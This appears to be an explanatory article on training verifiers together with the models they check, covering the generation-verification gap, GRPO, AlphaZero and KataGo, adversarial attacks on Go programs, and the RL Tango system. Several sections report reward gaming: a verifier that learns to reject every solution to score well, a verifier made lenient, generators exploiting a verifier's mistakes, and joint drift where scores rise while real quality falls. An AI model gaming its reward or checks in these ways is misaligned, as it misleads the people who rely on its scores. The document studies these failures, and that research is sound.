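# Training verifiers alongside the models they check

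## What is a verification advantage, and why does it run out?

Verifier co-training is a family of machine-learning methods that train a generator, which produces answers, together with a verifier, which judges whether those answers are correct. The answers may be moves in a board game, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs or written proofs. The generator and verifier may be separate models or one model doing both jobs. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and is motivated by a shortage of training data. Having human experts write and label answers is slow and expensive. A model can write its own answers almost without limit, but they are worth training on only if something can tell the good ones from the bad.

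A small experiment suggests how much a good judge could help. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices. Eigenvalues are characteristic numbers that ordinary software can calculate, so the experimenters always knew the right answer. For each matrix they drew 50 candidate answers from the model. The candidate the model ranked highest was right, to within 1%, in 19% of cases, while the best of the 50 was right in 60%, so the model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first.

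### Rewards and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the generator (often called the policy) samples several outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. The reward can come from ground truth, a standard of correctness that neither the generator nor the verifier can alter, such as an answer key, the rules of a game, tests that a program must pass, or software that checks formal proofs. Where no such standard exists, or where it covers only part of what matters, the reward has to come from a verifier.

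For language models a common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question GRPO samples a group of answers, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and scores them all. It then converts each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

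GRPO makes answers that score above their group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable, with limits on how far a single update can move the generator. Proximal Policy Optimization, an earlier standard method, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the generator, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. Only score differences within a group affect training, so the generator learns nothing about a question if the verifier gives every answer to it the same score.

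### The generation–verification gap

The case for using a verifier is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A person may need an hour to solve a sudoku but only a minute to check the solution. The verification advantage is how much better a generator's accepted outputs are than its unfiltered ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal measure of it, the generation–verification gap.

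Let $f$ be the generator, $g$ the verifier, and $J(f)$ the expected utility of the generator's outputs. If a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, $J(f)$ is simply accuracy. The verifier gives each output a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. Multiplying the probability of every output by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to one, gives a reweighted generator, $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$. The gap is the expected utility of the reweighted outputs minus that of the raw ones:

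$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

If answers that score above a threshold get a weight of 1 and those below it get 0, the reweighting is a filter, and the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Reinforcement learning fits the same definition, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. The gap must be positive if the weights correlate positively with true utility on every question. Otherwise it can be zero or negative.

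Song and colleagues also point out that a generator with 99% accuracy has at most one point left to gain, and that its few remaining errors are likely to be very subtle. Their relative gap therefore divides the improvement on each question $x$ by the room for improvement on that question, and averages the result over all questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

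Here $J_x$ is expected utility on the single question $x$, and $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible utility.

Measuring the gap separately from the training step guards against crediting the gap with accuracy gains that have other causes. When Song and colleagues trained two mid-sized models on answers that the models had filtered themselves, accuracy rose by more than the gap could account for. The extra gain came from the models learning to put their answers in the format that the benchmark expected, which is unrelated to judging answers well.

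The size of the gap depends on the task, sometimes in ways the sudoku intuition doesn't predict. The same researchers gave four-by-four sudokus to models of the Qwen-2 family. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, was right 9% of the time unaided and gained 17 points from filtering its own answers, while the smaller ones gained essentially nothing. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point at every size, which the researchers explain by saying that a fact was either in a model's training data or not. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and tested them after every pass through the data. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the difference usually closed as both skills saturated. The results probably differ partly because Davidson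 and colleagues supplied the candidate answer, whereas the trivia experiment filtered the model's own samples, and a filter cannot select a right answer that the model never produces.

### A worked example

If a generator answers 40% of questions correctly, 400 of every 1,000 answers are right and 600 are wrong. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones (its false accept rate) accepts 360 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 75% of the 480 accepted answers are right. If training then raises the generator's own accuracy to that same 75%, and the verifier's pass rates hold, it accepts 675 right answers and 50 wrong ones out of 1,000, so 93% of the accepted answers are right.

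But the remaining errors may be subtler than the ones that training removed. If 80% of them pass, the verifier accepts 200 wrong answers along with the 675 right ones. That means 77% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 75% without a filter, so the generator has almost nothing to learn from.

| Generator's accuracy | False accept rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap | Relative gap |
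|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 75% | 35 points | 58% |
| 75% | 20% | 93% | 18 points | 72% |
| 75% | 80% | 77% | 2 points | 9% |

The absolute gap halves even when the verifier stays equally accurate, because less room remains, while the relative gap rises. The relative gaps treat all questions as equally hard. Both gaps shrink sharply when the false accept rate rises. The advantages in GRPO then shrink too. In a large group, the average distance between a right and a wrong answer falls from about 1.6 standard deviations to 0.3.

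Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio between the verifier's two pass rates, which is 4.5 at its best and 1.125 once subtle errors get through. Feng and colleagues describe verifiers by the same two rates and derive a breakdown point, the generator error rate beyond which filtered data does more harm than good. It is 82% for the verifier at its best, 53% when the false accept rate rises to 80%, and 50% with no filter. Their theorem covers an idealised case, a simple classifier that chooses between two labels and has unlimited data, where a bare majority of right labels is enough to train a perfect model. A generator that imitates accepted answers doesn't have this protection and will tend to reproduce errors in proportion to their share of those answers.

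A false accept rate of 80% is plausible, because the errors left after a round of filtering are the ones that got past the verifier. If the verifier always gave the same verdict on the same answer and the generator copied the accepted answers exactly, every output would pass after a single round, right or wrong, and the gap would be zero. Real systems are less extreme, because a language model's verdicts vary from run to run and generators generalise from their training answers. Still, Song and colleagues saw the gap fall almost to zero within two or three rounds when models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers.

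### Why a frozen verifier limits improvement

A frozen verifier is one whose parameters stay fixed while the generator trains. Its accuracy holds for the kind of answers it was trained on, but each update moves the generator further from those answers. The resulting loss of accuracy is called staleness. Song and colleagues found some evidence of it when they paired verifiers and generators of different sizes. For any given verifier, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable. However, they compared different generators, so their result is only weak evidence about how one generator changes over time.

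*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan et al., 2026) follows a single 4-billion-parameter model through training. With a frozen verifier, the rate of wrong verdicts rose above 35%, and the generator's score on AIME25, a set of thirty competition problems, rose only from 7.8% to 9.8%. When the verifier trained too, the generator reached 18.2%. AIME25 is a small test, but the generator also scored lower with the frozen verifier on the four other benchmarks in the comparison.

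A verifier's bias can limit how much a model improves, even if the verifier has not become outdated. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple statistical model that is repeatedly retrained on its own data, filtered by a fixed verifier. The verifier accepts data close enough to its estimate of the truth. Early rounds help because the filter discards noise. Over many rounds, with enough data in each, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including its errors, so the gains level off or reverse unless the verifier has no bias.

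The researchers then tried the procedure on a generator of handwritten digits that began with only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtering by a verifier trained on 60,000 images, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.6. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse. The proof concerns linear regression, which has a single true answer to converge on, and the researchers acknowledge that natural language may have no such answer.

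### Reasons to train the verifier too, and reasons for caution

The obvious remedy for staleness is to keep retraining the verifier on on-policy outputs, meaning answers sampled from the current generator. *DeepSeekMath* proposed this in its iterative version of GRPO, which collects fresh samples from the generator, continues training the verifier on them, and mixes in 10% of older data. The hope is that the verifier learns to catch each new kind of error as it appears and so keeps its advantage. DeepSeek's later proof-writing system, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), uses the same idea. Its developers alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the generator, and spent more computation on checking as the proofs became harder to judge.

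Developers also hope that practice at checking will make a model better at answering. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even models that produce good solutions often fail to judge them reliably without ground truth. Its developers added training phases in which the model verified its own current outputs, and they report faster convergence and better generation. These results come from the developers' account of their own model. The checking phases also included safeguards against shortcuts, one of which tied the reward for checking to the quality of the answer being checked.

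These hopes may fail because of joint drift, in which the verifier's scores rise while independently measured quality stalls or falls. If the verifier is trained on its own labels, an error it misses is rewarded in the generator and then labeled correct in the next verifier's training data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which refreshing a stale judge on its own labels produced only brief recoveries, and its peak agreement with an external panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Another worry is that training may raise the reward by making the verifier lenient, which is easier than improving the answers. This is especially likely when the same model earns and awards the reward.

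How serious these risks are depends partly on whether the two roles share a model. A survey by V, Rathee and Anand (2025), *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, lists examples of both: RL Tango trains a generator and a verifier in tandem, while RL^V trains one model on both objectives. In Li and colleagues' system, a single set of parameters answers a question and then, given a different instruction, checks the candidate answers. One update combines the errors from both tasks. Sharing saves memory and lets learning in one role help the other, but every update to the generator also changes the verifier, and a gap in the model's knowledge is likely to affect both roles. Two separate models need more computing resources, but developers can update them on different schedules or stop updating one of them. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time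 Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a verifier, freezes it, and then trains the generator to revise its answers in response to the verifier's comments. The generator's first attempts also improved, even without the verifier.

The source of the reward matters at least as much. In that last system the reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one, so a mistaken comment from the verifier can mislead the generator for a while but cannot earn it any reward. A verifier can also learn from an answer key, receiving a reward when its verdict agrees with the key. The key is available only during training, and the goal is a verifier that still works on questions without one.

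Other systems never have an answer key. Li and colleagues sample many answers and use the majority answer as a provisional label when agreement is high. When agreement is low, the verifier chooses among the candidates. *VeriFine* (2026) trains a model to plan physical actions, using a separate judge that needs no reference answers, and human guidance recalibrates the judge when verification becomes the bottleneck. Board games don't have this problem because the rules decide the result of every finished game.

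## How does AlphaZero train its player and its evaluator together?

AlphaZero is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, developed it from AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go without studying any human games. In both programs a single neural network proposes moves and judges positions, so training improves a generator and a verifier together. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues then trained AlphaZero on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won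 28, drew 72 and lost none.

### How the program chooses a move

The network takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs through separate final layers, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move. The value head estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, as a number $v$ from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). The heads share most of the network's parameters.

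AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. For each move $a$ the search keeps a count $N(s,a)$ of how often it has tried the move, and an average $Q(s,a)$ of the values it found afterwards. Every simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

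$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the policy head's probability and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. At first the search favours moves that the policy head rates highly. The second term shrinks as a move accumulates visits, so the average value matters more. When a simulation reaches a position the search hasn't seen, the network evaluates it once, and that estimate enters the average of every move on the path. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result instead.

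AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The visit counts then become a new set of move probabilities, each proportional to the move's count raised to the power $1/\tau$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the choice of moves varies. At 1, the program plays each move with probability proportional to its visits, and near 0 it always plays the most visited one. AlphaGo Zero used 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game and a value near 0 after that. It also added random noise to the policy head's probabilities for the current position, so the search would sometimes try unlikely moves.

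### What the network learns from a game

The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules give a result $z$. It stores each position along with the search's probabilities $\pi$ and the result, and then trains the network to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result and the value head's estimate. The middle term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ match the search's. The last term, scaled by a small weight $c$, penalises large parameters $\theta$ to make the network less likely to memorise its training games.

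Suppose the policy head gives three legal moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the value head rates the position at 0.2. The search visits the moves 400, 1,100 and 100 times, so $\pi$ is 25%, 69% and 6%. The player to move chooses the second move and eventually loses. The policy term is 1.10, and would fall to 0.78 if the policy head matched the search exactly. The value term is $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$. The update lowers the value head's estimate of the position and raises the probability of the second move, even though that player lost.

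This differs from GRPO, where the reward for an answer directly changes the probability of that answer. AlphaZero's policy head learns only from the search, and the result of the game affects it indirectly, by improving the value estimates that later searches use. The improved network then guides new searches, which produce better moves to learn from. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network.

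Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same idea for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls it Expert Iteration. The tree search, a slow "expert", finds good moves, and the neural network, a fast "apprentice", learns to imitate them and then guides the next search. According to the paper, progress is limited by how much better the expert plays than the apprentice and by how much of that difference the apprentice learns. If the search mostly chooses the same moves as the network, the network has little to learn, however many games the program plays. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives the same warning about using very short searches to save computation.

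The Hex experiments also show why it helps to learn from all the visit counts. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the move the search chose and another to match the search's whole distribution of visits. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the network trained on the distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger. (A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of the time.) When the search rates two moves almost equally, the distribution shows that confusing them does little harm.

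### Which part is the verifier?

AlphaZero splits the verifier's job among several parts. Its search chooses better moves than the policy head because it combines many value estimates with exact knowledge of where each move leads. This difference in move quality is AlphaZero's version of the verification advantage.

The value head makes the search practical by estimating who will win from a given position. Without it, the program would have to play every line to the end of the game, as earlier versions of AlphaGo partly did. Even with the value head, judging moves takes most of the computation. Training used 5,000 first-generation chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train the networks.

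DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "its own teacher", which is accurate for the moves, but the results came from the rules of the game, which neither the policy head nor the value head could change. The program's own judgement decided the result only when it resigned, which it did to save computation when the search's estimate fell below a threshold. Its developers had it play 10% of games to the end regardless, and adjusted the threshold to keep the share of resigned games that were still winnable below 5%.

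### How much the search and the shared network add

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion with the help of search, so the network had learned a lot of skill, but search still added 2,130 points. In Song and colleagues' language models, by contrast, the verification advantage soon ran out. Better networks also produced better searches in AlphaGo Zero, but the Elo comparison comes from the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the search's lead grew or shrank during training.

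The developers also trained four versions of the system on the same set of self-play games. Each version used either one network for both jobs or two separate ones, and either an older or a newer network design. Combining the jobs made the network slightly worse at predicting human professionals' moves, but it reduced the error in predicting who won and added about 600 Elo points. Switching to the newer design added a similar amount. The developers attribute part of the gain from combining the jobs to faster computation, and more of it to the network learning a common representation for both.

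The experiment shows that sharing parameters helps, but all four networks learned from a fixed set of games, so it doesn't show what happens when separate networks generate their own data over many rounds. The developers also tuned the search for AlphaGo Zero, which had a combined network, and this may have favoured the combined versions.

### Why good value estimates are harder to learn

The policy head gets far more information from each game than the value head does. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains, the search produces a policy target for every position as soon as it finishes, while the value target arrives only when the game ends. A 200-move game gives 200 sets of move probabilities but only one result, which the program attaches to all 200 positions.

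Trudeau and Bowling argue in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) that this shortage slows the whole training loop, because the search improves on the policy head only if the value estimates are accurate enough. The results are also noisy, since a single blunder near the end can make a good position look bad. When AlphaGo Zero's developers trained a network on human games, they had a related problem and had to reduce the weight of the value term to 0.01 to keep the network from memorising the results. In self-play, which constantly supplies new games, they weighted the value and policy terms equally.

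For Expert Iteration, Anthony and colleagues estimated that training a value network would take more than 100,000 independent games, far more than they could practically play with the full search. They used games between copies of the fast apprentice instead, so their value head learned to predict the results of a weaker player than the full search it guided.

Trudeau and Bowling's remedy, Go-Exploit, starts many training games from positions stored from earlier games or searches. These games are shorter, so the same amount of computation produces more independent results. Go-Exploit also reaches more varied positions late in the game, where AlphaZero rarely explores because it randomises only its early moves. In Connect Four and in Go on a small 9×9 board, Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same number of training steps, and it won when the two played each other.

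### When the two heads disagree

The loss does not require the two heads to agree, so the policy head can favour a winning move while the value head rates the same position as lost. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found many such contradictions in games small enough to have known solutions. AlphaZero played tic-tac-toe optimally after training, but when the researchers checked its value head on every legal position, they found many serious errors, including confident predictions of a loss in won positions. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited during training.

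Four-by-four tic-tac-toe and Connect Four have too many positions to check one by one. Grupen and colleagues therefore had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, choosing its lowest-rated move each time, which led it into unfamiliar positions. They collected the endgame positions where the value estimate had a squared error above 1, meaning it was off by more than the difference between a draw and a win. They found 10,241 such positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four, with average squared errors of 2.63 and 2.36 out of a maximum of 4. These averages cover only positions selected for their large errors.

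The measure of disagreement between the heads is harder to interpret. It converts the value head's estimates of the possible next positions into move probabilities, then calculates how far those are from the policy's. Because the estimates lie between −1 and 1, the resulting probabilities can't strongly favor one move. If a Connect Four position has one winning move and six losing ones, even a perfect value head gives the winning move only 55%. A policy that always plays the winning move then gets a disagreement score of 0.59, although neither head is wrong. AlphaZero's average on the Connect Four failures was 0.975, so some of the reported disagreement may come from the measure itself. This might also explain why a version of AlphaZero that trained from random starting positions, and had nearly perfect value estimates, got a worse disagreement score than the ordinary version. The value errors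 are stronger evidence because they are measured against the games' true solutions.

Grupen and colleagues reduced these errors by choosing some training moves with the value head instead of the search, and by adding rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions for which the value head gave inconsistent values. On the positions they had collected, the average value error fell by 55% in the larger tic-tac-toe and 45% in Connect Four, and training took no longer. The errors had been easy to overlook because the search compensated for them in ordinary play.

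### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Search doesn't always compensate, and the best evidence comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains much as AlphaZero does. Wu (2019), its creator, reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable systems. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Later versions are much stronger.

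In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary began with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas ordinary self-play search assumes that the opponent will choose moves as the program itself would. This required being able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its parameters. Because a beginner would lose every game to a superhuman opponent, the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

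Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

They trained another adversary against the protected program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded and captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games, though they played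 only 50.

The adversary took about 14% as much computation to train as KataGo, and human amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. More search helped somewhat, but the search relied on the same value head to judge the positions it reached. It can correct the value head's mistakes only when it looks far enough ahead to find a position that the value head judges correctly.

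### How true results can teach a false evaluation

One reason a value head trained on millions of correctly scored games can be so wrong is that the loss is an average over the positions that self-play produces. Suppose ring-shaped groups of this kind appear in one training position out of 100,000, and the value head is as wrong as possible about each one. The squared error of 4 on those positions adds only 0.00004 to the average loss, so training does little to correct it.

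The search can make such positions even rarer. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that ordinary search avoids because it looks slightly worse than the alternatives. The positions that follow it never enter the training data, even though the network seriously misjudges some of them. The paper proposes a search that seeks out these positions so that the next round of training can correct the errors.

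The labels can also mislead. The result $z$ is always correct for the game that the program played, but it is only evidence about who should have won from a given position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares self-play results with a perfect evaluator in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. It finds positions that a player should have lost but went on to win, and the value head learns to rate those positions as good. The study used three training runs and a sample of positions, so it shows that this happens but not how often it happens across the whole game.

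KataGo's weakness may combine both problems. In self-play, the same network controls both sides. If neither side's search finds the way to capture a ring-shaped group, the group survives, its owner often wins, and the result supports the mistaken evaluation. An opponent that could make this capture would provide the missing evidence, but self-play doesn't include one.

### How well the defences held

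Adding the missing positions to KataGo's training helped but did not fix the problem, which suggests that missing evidence was only part of it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the attack.

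Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence. They also tested two other defences. In the first, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. The table gives the win rates of adversaries that the two teams trained against each version.

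| Version under attack | KataGo simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defences, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. The forms differ in ways that look minor to a human player, but a defence against one often failed against the next. Further training also produced a new kind of attack. One adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more.

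The defences did increase the computation needed for a successful attack. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat all of the first eight adversaries. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computation, and that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. Finding the attacks is harder, since training the adversaries in their experiment took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

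The vision transformer result makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play itself is the most likely cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way has little incentive to explore certain mistakes. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents but didn't test this.

### What language tasks lack

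AlphaZero's loop depends on the exact rules of board games, which most language tasks lack. The rules let the search compute which moves are legal and what position each one produces. An argument in ordinary English has no exact rules for which steps are valid. Formal proof languages and computer programs come closer, because software can check each proof step or run the code, but only once someone has stated precisely what the proof or program should achieve.

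Results are also easy to get in games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, and the rules determined every result without human help. A program can check answers to mathematics problems against a key, but someone has to write the problems and their answers. A correct final answer can still mislead, because a flawed argument sometimes reaches the right number, just as a player sometimes wins from a lost position. An essay or a piece of advice may have no final result, so a verifier for such work needs evidence from outside the task's own rules.

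Search in a game reliably improves on the raw policy, and in AlphaGo Zero it added 2,130 Elo points. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to sample many answers and have a verifier select the best, which works only as well as the verifier does. A language model can also explore a chain of reasoning step by step, as AlphaZero explores moves, but it must estimate whether each step is sound, and it may never reach a point where a rule determines whether the reasoning is correct.

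Wang and colleagues caution that their result might not carry over to other systems, since Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier cases, because Go programs are far better than humans on average and an attacker can only place stones or pass. The game is also adversarial, so playing well and resisting attack should be the same skill. A language model receives almost unlimited kinds of input, and its verifier often has no exact result to learn from. A verifier that trains only on its generator's outputs is therefore likely to have more blind spots than KataGo's value head, and ones that are harder to find.

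## How is a separate verifier trained alongside a language model?

An answer key shows only whether a language model's final answer is right, so a verifier that reads the working can help check the steps that led there. *RL Tango* (2025), by researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, describes a system that trains a generator and a separate verifier model in alternation, both by reinforcement learning.

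The generator began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The verifier began as Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size that is worse at mathematics but can read longer texts. The researchers first trained the generator on worked solutions to 113,000 problems, so that it would divide its working into marked steps. They then ran reinforcement learning on 455,000 problems with known answers, updating the verifier once for every three generator updates.

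### How the rewards work

The generator writes several solutions to each problem. The verifier reads the problem and one solution, without the answer key. It writes a judgement of every step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The generator's first reward comes from the key: 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Its second comes from the verifier. If a solution has $K$ steps, step $k$ earns

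$$r_k = \frac{y_k}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the verifier approves the step and −1 if it rejects it. Dividing by $K$ keeps the total between −1 and 1 however many steps the solution has.

The verifier's own reward is

$$r_v = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{format}}$$

Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the overall verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise. The format score starts at 1 and falls with each formatting error, such as a missing step judgement. The reward does not depend on whether the step judgements are right, because nobody has labelled the steps. The system relies on the verifier learning to judge steps well in order to get the overall verdict right.

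GRPO then converts the generator's two rewards into advantages. The outcome advantage $\hat{A}_{\text{out}}$ is the usual one. For the step advantage, the algorithm pools the step rewards of every solution in the group, $R_{\text{step}}$, and normalises them. Each token receives the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{step},t} = \sum_{k\,:\,I(k)\ge t}\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(R_{\text{step}})}{\text{std}(R_{\text{step}})}$$

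where $I(k)$ is the position of the last token in step $k$. A weight $\alpha$ blends the two:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\hat{A}_{\text{step},t}$$

Suppose the generator writes two four-step solutions. The first is correct, and the verifier approves every step. The second is wrong, and the verifier rejects its last two steps. With the answer key alone, every token of the second solution has an advantage of −1. With the verifier and $\alpha = 0.1$, the advantages for its four steps are −1.13, −1.19, −1.25 and −1.07. The largest penalty falls on the third step, the first one the verifier rejected.

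In the GRPO version, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, so the verifier influences the generator mainly early in training. Later, when the generator has had more time to find and exploit the verifier's mistakes, the reward depends almost entirely on the answer key.

### Why the verifier began by rejecting everything

Early in training most solutions were wrong, so a verdict of "incorrect" usually earned the reward. With ordinary GRPO advantages, the verifier soon judged every solution incorrect. If 90% of solutions are wrong, such a verifier is right 90% of the time without having learned to check them.

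GRPO has difficulty correcting a verifier that keeps rejecting right solutions, because it learns only from score differences within a group of sampled verdicts. If every verdict in the group is "incorrect" when the solution is right, they all score zero for correctness, and the verifier learns nothing from its mistake.

The problem also affects the generator. If the verifier rejects every step of a two-step solution and a four-step solution, each step of the short one earns −1/2 and each step of the long one earns −1/4. After normalisation, the long solution has a positive step advantage and the short one has a negative step advantage, even though the verifier rejected every step of both.

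To reduce the imbalance between right and wrong solutions, the researchers use class-aware reweighting, which multiplies each of the verifier's advantages by a factor that depends on whether the solution was right. The two factors are inversely proportional to the square roots of the numbers of right and wrong solutions, averaged over recent batches. If 10% of solutions are right, the factor for right solutions is three times as large as the factor for wrong ones. Wrong solutions still outweigh right ones in total, but by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Reweighting can work only while the verifier still varies its verdicts, because multiplying an advantage of zero leaves it at zero.

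The verifier also had 40 warm-up updates before its judgements reached the generator. As right solutions become the majority, the same formula gives more weight to the wrong ones, which should help prevent the opposite collapse, where the verifier accepts everything.

### What the two models gained

The table compares generators after 200 updates, with and without the verifier. The figures are the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

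| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | GRPO with Tango |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| Average | 37.0 | 46.1 |

The score on AIME 2025 doubled, but only from three problems solved to six. The gain on MATH-500, 34 more problems out of 500, is firmer evidence, and average gains were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. Accuracy also rose from 57.6% to 61.1% on four tests of logic, code, common sense and reading tables, none of which were used in training. With the verifier, the generator needed only 60 updates to match what plain GRPO reached in 200, but that count leaves out the computation needed to train and run the verifier.

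The researchers tested the verifier on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions labeled to show where the reasoning goes wrong. The score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tango, 7B | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
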